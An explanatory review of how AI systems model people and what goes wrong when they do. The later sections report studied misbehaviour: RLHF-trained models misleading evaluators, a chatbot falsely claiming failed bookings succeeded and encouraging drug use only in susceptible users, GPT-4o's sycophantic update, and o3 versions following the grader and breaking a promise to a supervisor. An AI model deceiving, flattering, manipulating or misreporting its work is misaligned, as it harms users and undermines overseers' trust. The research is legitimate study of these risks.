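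The evaluator gives each feature a weight. The rating is found by multiplying each feature's weight by the strength the evaluator believes it has, then adding the results. The true value is calculated the same way, with the same weights but the true strengths. The system receives only the ratings and infers the weights from them.

For example, suppose an evaluator rates a working program +1 without noticing a security hole in it. The rating shows that working is worth +1 to them, but not how much they mind security holes. A method that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would conclude that the hole did no harm. If the evaluator then notices a hole in a second working program and rates it −4, the hole must be worth −5. The system can then infer that the first program was also worth −4, even though the evaluator rated it +1.

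Lang and Forré prove exactly when this works. The ratings leave undecided only those changes to the weights that would keep every rating the same but alter the true value of something the machine could do. If there are no such changes, Lang and Forré call the model complete, and the ratings determine the true value of everything the machine could do. A sufficient condition is that the true features of any possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of what the evaluator perceived in the examples. Evaluators may therefore be wrong about many things they see, provided that the system models their errors correctly and that the evaluators sometimes recognise each thing that matters.

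Nobody has an exact list of what an evaluator cares about or notices. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the correct model allows. They suggest using the internal activity of a very capable language model as the list of features, and prompting or training a copy of it to represent things as a typical evaluator would. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and tested none of it. The copy would have to overlook the same things people do, even though the model is chosen because it detects more.

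### The case for models that people can read

*Building machines that learn and think with people* makes the fullest argument for giving human models an explicit structure. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) want machines that understand their users, that their users can understand, and that share an accurate picture of the world with them. They doubt that training on ever more human text and feedback will reliably produce such machines, because a system can imitate what people say without reasoning about what they think. They would rather engineers build in the findings from cognitive science that people have goals, hold beliefs that may be false, and make sensible use of limited time and memory.

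One example is WatChat, which explains to programmers why their code did something unexpected. It represents each possible misunderstanding as a faulty version of the programming language's rules. When a result surprises a programmer, WatChat searches for the faulty version that would have produced what they expected, then explains how it differs from the real rules. Another system, CLIPS, follows instructions such as a cook's request to prepare the vegetables while the cook kneads the dough. It infers what the cook is making by using a language model to estimate how likely someone with each possible plan would be to say those words, and combining this with what the cook has been doing. If pizza is the most likely dish, CLIPS can select the vegetables for a pizza and chop them.

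Systems like these need little data about any particular person. Their models are also programs, so an engineer can open one, find the misunderstanding it attributes to a user, and change it. Engineers can't do this with a clone or with Centaur. However, Collins and colleagues support their case with examples and don't test structured models against black-box ones on the same task. They acknowledge that some cognitive scientists reject parts of the theory. They also warn that anyone can use a model of people to mislead, manipulate or watch them, a risk that is presumably greatest with the models that are easiest to query.

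An explicit human model also needs a source for its structure. WatChat can find only misunderstandings it can express as faulty rules. If a programmer is confused in some other way, it will clearly explain a mistake the programmer didn't make.

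## What happens when the human model is wrong

A theory-of-mind model like WatChat's goes wrong when people differ from what its designers assumed. A black-box model assumes much less, but it can fail in situations missing from its training data. Swamy and colleagues compared these weaknesses in a simulated driving task, where they also tested a robot with no separate human model.

### Merging in front of another driver

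The robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with a human driver behind it in the middle or left lane. Two trucks ahead occupy the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It earns the most reward by pulling in ahead of the driver, who will slow down to make room. A robot that expects the driver not to slow down will wait for them to pass.

A program played the human driver. In the first experiment, it planned and chose exactly as the theory-of-mind robot assumed drivers do. The theory-of-mind and black-box models both started with recordings of this driver alone on the road. The recordings showed how the driver kept to a lane and sped up, but not how it reacted to other cars.

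The theory-of-mind robot could merge in front of the driver from the start. Its designers had built in the assumption that drivers avoid collisions, so it could predict that the driver would brake. The black-box robot let the driver pass. Giving it more recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed didn't help, because the driver hardly had to react in them.

Having the black-box robot collect its own data didn't help either. It predicted that the driver wouldn't react, so it never pulled in front and never collected data on the driver making room. It caught up with the theory-of-mind robot only when the researchers gave it recordings of an ideal robot merging, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The robot without a human model needed several orders of magnitude more data and still never came close to matching the other two. But it was at a disadvantage because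 it also had to learn how cars move, which was built into the other two.

The theory-of-mind robot was partly lucky in where it started. Swamy and colleagues think it could have got stuck in the same way if its early training had not led it to predict some reaction.

### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers then changed the simulated driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one looked only a single step ahead, and one swerved away whenever the robot angled slightly towards its lane. Another stopped suddenly if a car behind it came within two car lengths. The most hostile version tried to stay in front of the robot.

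The theory-of-mind robot still did better at first. With enough data, the black-box robot caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the theory-of-mind robot's predictions were wrong. With the hostile driver, for example, the theory-of-mind robot predicted that the driver would slow down more than it did. The robot also didn't plan far enough ahead to account for the later benefit of merging. The wrong prediction offset this by making the merge look worthwhile immediately, so the robot merged and earned more reward over the whole drive.

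A robot's score can be a poor measure of how good its human model is. In an earlier version of the task, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get the driver to move over. Most wrong predictions also had the driver leaving the lane, so the robot still chose the right plan. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform best in most environments, given enough of the right data.

The theory-of-mind model also tended to transfer better when the researchers trained the robots with the original driver and tested them with modified ones. Three of the modified drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the theory-of-mind robot kept trying to merge. The black-box model predicted these drivers poorly because they produced situations that were not in its training data. Assuming that drivers avoid collisions is useful because it holds for many kinds of driver. But the researchers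 invented all eight drivers, and real ones may differ from the model in ways that make its predictions worse.

### How prediction errors grow

Black-box and implicit models are more likely to fail on longer tasks, because they learn from situations that came up in training and the machine's own actions can lead to new ones. A mistake in a new situation makes the next one even less like those in training, so further mistakes become more likely. The Overcooked planner that got stuck in a loop had a model of a cook slightly different from its actual partner.

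*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the problem using a cloned model that never recovers from a mistake. If the model's error rate is ε, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and that mistake spoils that step and every later one. With an error rate of one step in a hundred, the model would spoil on average 0.5 steps of a 10-step task, 2 steps of a 20-step task and 37 steps of a 100-step task. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the average for the 100-step task would be 1.

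For short tasks, doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives εT² as the general limit on the extra loss over T steps. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the clone act, asks the person what they would have done in the situations it got into, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats. If the person could always recover from one mistake with a loss of at most u, the extra loss falls to roughly uεT. With u = 2, the clone in the example would lose about 2 steps in 100 instead of 37.

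But DAgger needs a person who can say what they would do in situations they didn't choose. The clone must also reach the situations that matter. The black-box robot in the merging task collected data from its own driving and still never learned that drivers make room.

Later theory shows that the loss does not always grow rapidly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study clones whose training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the clone gave to the action the person took. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation, and the clone's network can represent their policy, the loss need only grow in proportion to T. For people who act partly at random, the loss can still grow with T² unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Most human partners act partly at random, so the linear result doesn't cover them.

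Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as turning a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with task length, even in a stable system, but that recordings with good coverage avoid this. Foster and colleagues found no growth in a simulated walking task with continuous actions, so the exponential result shows only what can happen.

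### When a wrong assumption produces confidence

A machine with a wrong theory-of-mind model can draw confident but false conclusions from good evidence. The simplest case is someone whose choices are noisier than the machine assumes. In the earlier tea and coffee example, a machine that assumes β = 5 becomes 99.3% sure of someone's favourite drink after one cup. If the person's true β is 1, the machine is right only 73% of the time, because a tea lover would take coffee on about one morning in four.

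More observations would fix part of this error. The tea lover takes tea more often than coffee, so the machine eventually learns which drink they prefer. But it interprets the many cups of coffee as a sign of a weak preference, and infers that the preference for tea is only a fifth as strong as it really is. It might then decide that making tea isn't worth the effort.

A machine can fail badly if it assumes that people's choices contain no noise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A machine inferred the rewards from their movements and was scored on how much reward it would earn by acting on its inferences. When the simulated person chose noisily, the machine earned 8.5% of the possible reward if it assumed perfect choices and 90.7%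 if it assumed noise.

People's mistakes often follow a pattern, and more observation may then make the machine more confident in the wrong answer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A machine that assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. In their simulations, this kind of error could leave the machine worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guesses.

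Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time, but a machine that assumes people overvalue immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Whether a nearly correct model is good enough

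No human model will be perfect, so a lot depends on whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by proving that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong.

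The proof constructs a hypothetical person who behaves very oddly. If the recordings show a driver turning the wheel by 12.3 degrees, this person is far more likely to turn it by exactly 12.3 than by 12.2 or 12.4. These narrow spikes in probability hardly affect the person's driving overall, but they occur at exactly the actions the machine learns from. Hong and colleagues consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

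They then prove a more hopeful result. Let θ be the numbers that describe what the person wants, and D the average divergence between the assumed and real behaviour in situations the person gets into. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ 2D / c,

where c is larger if behaviour responds more sharply to what the person wants. Cutting D to a quarter would halve the limit on the typical error. The main condition is roughly that if making chocolate more valuable to someone has put them off vanilla, making it more valuable still won't bring them back to vanilla. This sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

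They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The machine had to infer the landing pad's location from how they flew. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on these flights to stand in for the players, then gave the machine a series of human models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the clone itself. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the machine located the pad, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, although the machine had to infer only one number.

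### The case for greater caution

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the standard human models still let a machine learn what a person wants, given unlimited data. A machine that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any error. One that uses the noisy-choice model can have the wrong β and still rank all possible policies as the person would. If it only has to find the best policy, it can succeed with anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever their pattern of mistakes. The short-sighted walker doesn't meet this condition, because they usually head for the wrong reward.

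None of the standard models is robust to an error about how actions change the world, or about how much less the person values later rewards (the discount rate). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, though they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for those that rank all policies identically, to 1, for opposites. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one.

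Suppose a person values a point on the next turn at 0.9 points now, but the machine assumes 0.91. One possible reward function gives 10,000 points for entering a room and takes away 10,989 for leaving it on the next turn. At 0.91, the two amounts cancel out, so the person's behaviour gives the machine no reason to reject this reward function. At 0.9, the visit is worth about 110 points, which may outweigh everything the person cares about. A machine that later planned with the correct rate would keep sending them into the room.

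A method that avoided enormous rewards would probably never choose this reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might remove such cases, but designers would have to be sure they had not excluded the true one.

The two pairs of results differ partly because they measure error differently. Suppose one person very slightly prefers tea and another very slightly prefers coffee. Hong and colleagues compare the raw numbers for these preferences, so they count the two people as close. Skalse and Abate rescale preferences to the same size before comparing them, so they count the same two people as opposites. They prove that opposites of this kind can behave almost identically. This is less alarming than it sounds, because serving either person the wrong drink would do little harm.

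Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate have a stronger objection to this assumption, which is false for most real tasks. The hopeful result can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit on D when the discount rate is wrong. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit is about 8.9. A D that large would allow the model to give a person's typical action a probability thousands of times too low.

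Improving a human model therefore seems worthwhile, but a small prediction error does not guarantee that the inferred goal is correct. The noise level matters least with plenty of data. Designers should worry more about how far ahead people look and what they believe their actions will do.

### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Irrational behaviour can also make goals easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who needed to merge between two cars and might care a lot or a little about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way in either case. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would drive off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

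The machine had to identify the right reward function out of four, which takes two bits of information. Watching the three-step driver gave it about one bit, and watching the seven-step driver gave it almost none. Noise can help for a similar reason. Someone who always picks their favourite drink reveals only which drink they prefer. If they sometimes pick another, how often they do so also reveals how strongly they prefer their favourite.

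The machine gains this information only if it models the irrationality correctly. A rough model may be enough, since the machine often did much better with the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy choice. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy choice. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But they simulated each bias separately, while a real person has several at once.

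### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. Their neural network takes a map and a reward function and predicts how the person will move. Training first fits the network to the person's way of planning, then adjusts the rewards until the predicted movements match the real ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the person's goals in some of the tasks are known, or that the person plans nearly perfectly, in which case training can start from a perfect planner. The table gives the percentage of the possible reward that the machine earned using the rewards it inferred.

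| Simulated person | Machine assumes perfect choice | Machine assumes noisy choice | Machine learns biases, some goals known | Machine learns biases from a near-perfect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Noisy, gives in to nearby temptations | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 |
| Noisy, overconfident | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 |
| Average of 12 types | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

Learning the biases was better on average than either fixed assumption. But without known goals or the near-perfect start, the average fell to about 3%.

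All the machines in the table used a neural network to imitate planning, and its errors reduced their performance by about as much as learning the biases improved it. When the person planned perfectly, a machine with an exact model of their planning earned 98%, while the one that learned biases and knew some goals earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need a middle course between fixed assumptions and pure learning for the foreseeable future. Their tests used 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people, far more than a household robot would be likely to get from its owner.

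### Language models expect people to be too rational

Language models contain a great deal of information about people, but they may not offer this middle course. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of human decisions. The models' predictions and simulations of people's choices were both more rational than the choices people actually made.

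The models did much better at inferring what someone wanted from a decision, and their conclusions closely matched people's. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's expectation that others will behave rationally. This supports Armstrong's idea of borrowing people's judgements of one another, but a machine that borrowed them would also inherit people's blind spots.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that language models in business experiments reproduced the direction of known human biases, such as overreacting to news when demand is stable, but their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's.

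These errors matter more now that researchers often use language models in place of human users when they test AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong, and many rated the agent more favourably. An agent that succeeds with them may never have been tested with an impatient customer who leaves out details such as the order number.

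In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

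The simulators are also difficult to check. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four sets of checks in the paper detected it.

### Choosing between the designs

The table compares the three designs, using the merging task for data needs and the wider evidence for the rest.

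| | No separate human model | Black-box model | Theory-of-mind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Several orders of magnitude more than the others | About ten times as much as theory of mind, including reactions to the machine | Least, if the assumptions are roughly right |
| Transfer to new people | Depends on how varied the training was | Poor when situations differ from the data | Better while the assumptions hold |
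| Ease of inspection | Researchers have to use probes and steering | Anyone can check the predictions, but not the reasons for them | Anyone can read the assumptions and the inferred goals |
| Typical failure | Bad actions in unfamiliar situations, with no forecast to check | Errors that grow as the forecast gets longer | Confidence in the wrong goal |

Prediction errors are the easiest to catch. If a black-box model forecasts that a driver will hold their speed and the driver brakes, the engineers have a record of the error. There is no such record when a model predicts behaviour perfectly and infers the wrong goal, as in the canteen case. The goals that a theory-of-mind model infers are easy to read, but someone who knows the person has to read them to spot the mistake.

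Engineers can also combine designs, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with piKL. Swamy and colleagues suggest relying on theory-of-mind assumptions while data is scarce and using more flexible models as it accumulates. A black-box model is probably the better choice for predicting the next second of traffic from millions of recorded journeys. A household robot that has watched its owner for one afternoon has little choice but to make assumptions, and it should keep asking about anything where a mistake would be serious.

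## When a system learns what looks good to people

Asking people to approve a machine's plans helps only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. An inaccurate model of people can lead a machine to a bad plan, but an accurate one can also cause problems. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that a system that models what people approve of may produce work that looks better than it is, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the work is good.

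### The transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a very capable AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first run it in isolation on data from made-up cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

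Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the system had produced them without modelling people. Such a system has no information about what impresses reviewers, so a design that impresses them probably does so because it is good. A system that models approval could also find designs that impress reviewers without being good, and may well do so if these are easier to find than good ones. The reviewers would have no separate measure of quality to tell the two apart. They need an independent audit, which is a check that shares as little information as possible with the process that produced the design.

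Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If f is the share of bad designs they approve, the chance that an approved design is good is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + f).

If half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, they can be 90% confident that a design they approve is good. If the system has learned their tastes and they approve 60% of its bad designs, they should be only 60% confident. If they approved 90% of the bad designs, approval would be worthless as evidence, because they would be just as likely to approve a bad design as a good one.

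Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score is a fairly good measure of what they know if they studied the subject, but if they studied only past papers, it mostly measures how well they take exams.

### Selection during training and afterwards

Leaving out human models would not remove the problem completely. When developers notice a flaw in a design, they will reject it, change the system and try again, so over many versions they will tend to keep systems whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying than selection inside the system, where a model of approval guides the search for a design, because that kind of selection happens far more often. Developers might reject a dozen versions, while a training run can score many thousands of outputs.

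The bias comes from the changes the developers make between attempts, because they can't tell a change that hides a flaw from one that removes it. Rejecting designs does no harm by itself. In the example where f is 10%, if the developers reran an unchanged system until they liked the result, 90% of the designs they accepted would still be good.

### How much the audit matters

Rohin Shah agreed in 2019 that losing independent audits was a drawback, but thought it counted only slightly against human models. He later added that designing the system well in the first place matters far more.

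The formula shows how he could be right. It assumes that half the designs are good, but information about people might also help a system produce a larger share of good designs. If six designs in seven were good, reviewers could be 90% confident in a design they liked even if they approved 60% of the bad ones. But the developers don't know how many of the designs are good, and the audit was supposed to help them find out.

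Shah also pointed out that no audit of this kind is fully independent, because a system can't produce designs that suit people without some information about what they want.

Other commenters suggested checks that rely less on approval. One noted that transport is an unusually easy case because engineers can measure travel times and reliability without asking anyone's opinion. Human values in general have no comparable measure. Another commenter suggested deliberately distorting people's approval before giving it to a system, then checking whether the system still avoids things those people would strongly condemn. This would show whether the system can tolerate a gap between approval and what people want, but only for distortions that someone has thought of.

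### Modelling people and manipulating them

A good psychological model of people would also help a system work out what mistakes they make and what they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that systems that model people are similar in design to systems that manipulate them.

A programming error, for example, might easily turn a system built to model people into one that manipulates them. OpenAI had a related accident in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward, so training favoured whatever people would rate lowest. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Because the reward contained information about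 what people objected to, reversing it led the model to produce exactly that. But the output didn't manipulate anyone, and anyone who read it could see that something had gone wrong.

Closeness could also mean that observers can't tell the two kinds of system apart. In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant called this his main concern. He thought 20 years of serious work might let researchers distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that is trying to manipulate its overseers from one that models them for legitimate reasons. Shah agreed that the second task was harder, but was much more optimistic about oversight.

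Suppose a tutoring program predicts how a student will respond to each possible explanation. One version chooses the explanation most likely to leave the student with a correct understanding, and another chooses the one most likely to make the student say they understand. Both versions contain the same human model, so finding that model with a probe would not reveal which version the program was. The two versions will also often choose the same explanation. To tell them apart, observers would need to find cases where they choose differently and know the subject well enough to recognise a bad explanation.

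One commenter thought the talk of closeness was magical thinking. The commenter imagined a data scientist training a simple statistical model on police records to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and argued that nobody would object that the model was too close to a system that commits perfect crimes. This is a good argument against treating every human model as dangerous. But the statistical model only makes predictions, and its predictions aren't selected for their effect on detectives. The concern is more serious for systems that choose what to say or do and are rewarded when people respond well, as chatbots are in human feedback training.

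### Flattery

Researchers call flattery and excessive agreement by chatbots "sycophancy". Training on human feedback can increase it because people tend to rate agreement highly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect from people's comparisons of answers to the reward model fitted to those comparisons, and then to the chatbot.

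A modest bias in the ratings can have a large effect. Human feedback training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. As in piKL, the best policy under that penalty weights each reply's original probability by exp(β × reward), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a chatbot originally agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and agreeing adds one point to its reward. Training would raise this rate to 54% at β = 1 and to 90% at β = 3, although the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

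*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a rater's choice between two answers leaves out most of what the rater cares about but still reflects whether an answer agrees with them. That claim seems too strong, since raters with more time or expertise should mistake agreement for quality less often. But more ratings of the same kind would probably repeat the same bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* instead proposes a training method that prevents the chatbot from learning to agree more often, and otherwise keeps the result as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

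A chatbot has to work out what a user thinks before it can agree with them, so sycophancy involves a simple human model. But it needs the same information to correct the user, and the training target determines whether it learns to agree or to correct.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

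The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The pre-release checks are a good example of an audit that isn't independent. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI had just begun rewarding the model in training for pleasing users, so their approval was weak evidence that it had improved. The experts knew OpenAI's written standards for how its models should behave, and their doubts deserved more weight. OpenAI later reached much the same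 conclusion.

The new reward suggests that the training target was largely responsible. Knowledge of individual users may also have contributed. OpenAI found that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much each one mattered.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

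Users might reasonably prefer a friendlier chatbot, so approving of a flattering one isn't always a mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied tasks with answers that are either right or wrong.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, with the option of running their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training on human feedback.

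The researchers wanted to know what ordinary training would do, so they didn't design the rewards to encourage deception. For the reading task, they tried one reward fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to do the same for the programming task. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

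| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. When the reward was based on ratings of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

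In the transit example, f is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve. If they kept approving correct outputs at the same rate, the rise in f alone would reduce the odds that an approved output was correct by 33% to 38%.

Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of knowledge about people. They trained the models again, but rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Both rounds of training started with the same knowledge of people, learned from text, so the change in reward must have made the difference.

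For the reading task, however, the two kinds of reward also contained different information. The rewards fitted to people's judgements were human models, so a language model trained on them could learn what people find persuasive. Rewarding correct answers removed both this information and the incentive to use it. The programming result is easier to interpret, because two simple tests contain very little information about human psychology. A program that passes simple tests but fails harder ones will mislead anyone who writes only simple tests, even if the model that wrote it has no representation of how people check programs.

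Wen and colleagues also tried a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The method did little better than guessing on their own model. This supports Garrabrant's concern about telling systems apart, although the models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Lang and Forré's proposal to model what evaluators believe might help, but it would require a more detailed human model.

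### A chatbot that treats susceptible users differently

The models in that experiment had no information about the particular people who would judge them, but a chatbot often has a lot of information about its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from their users, who were simulated by other language models. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training.

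In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Another setting resembled therapy. Users talked about temptations such as drug use, and susceptible users gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The researchers made only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot also received a description of each user, implying that the user either depended on the chatbot and was easily convinced or made their own decisions. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not present the susceptible users as gullible.

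The chatbot could learn this only because it had information that distinguished the users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, a harmful reply scores +1 with them and −1 with anyone else, and a responsible reply scores the reverse. A chatbot that can't tell users apart averages 0.96 if it always replies responsibly and −0.96 if it always replies harmfully, so training should make it responsible. A chatbot that can tell them apart can average 1 by treating them differently. The gain is only 0.04, and all of it comes from harming susceptible users.

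This result is better evidence against human models than the experiment with evaluators. The ratings gave the chatbot an incentive to cause harm, but it needed information about users to harm only those who would rate it highly for doing so. The result fits the earlier finding that agents learn more about their partners when they can influence them. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. It can still learn what works on raters in general, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

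When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Testing it with a random sample of users could also miss the problem, since a sample of 50 would contain no susceptible users about 36% of the time.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from making them.

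Williams and colleagues found similar problems in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not test these models with real users. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give ratings like these. It seems plausible that people who want encouragement would do so, but the experiment can't show how common such people are.

### Pleasing the grader

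AI companies also train language models on tasks that a program can score, such as coding problems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether this training teaches models to do what the scoring program, or grader, rewards even when their users or developers want something else. Usually nobody can tell, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want.

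The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created conflicts between the two:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and recorded how often each copy used each style.

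If R is the share of programs written in style A, the model's preference for the grader is

R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A).

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preferences more than the users'. The documents have to describe both sets of preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method nearly always identified which of these a model had been trained to please, but on three of the four sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

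They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't involve the grader.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed the same pattern.

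Both versions had trained on the same documents about the grader, so the late version's greater sensitivity probably came from its earlier reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that the late version was better at absorbing the documents, and found that none adequately accounted for the results. They acknowledge that they studied a single training run and mostly short tasks. The versions they tested also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaved.

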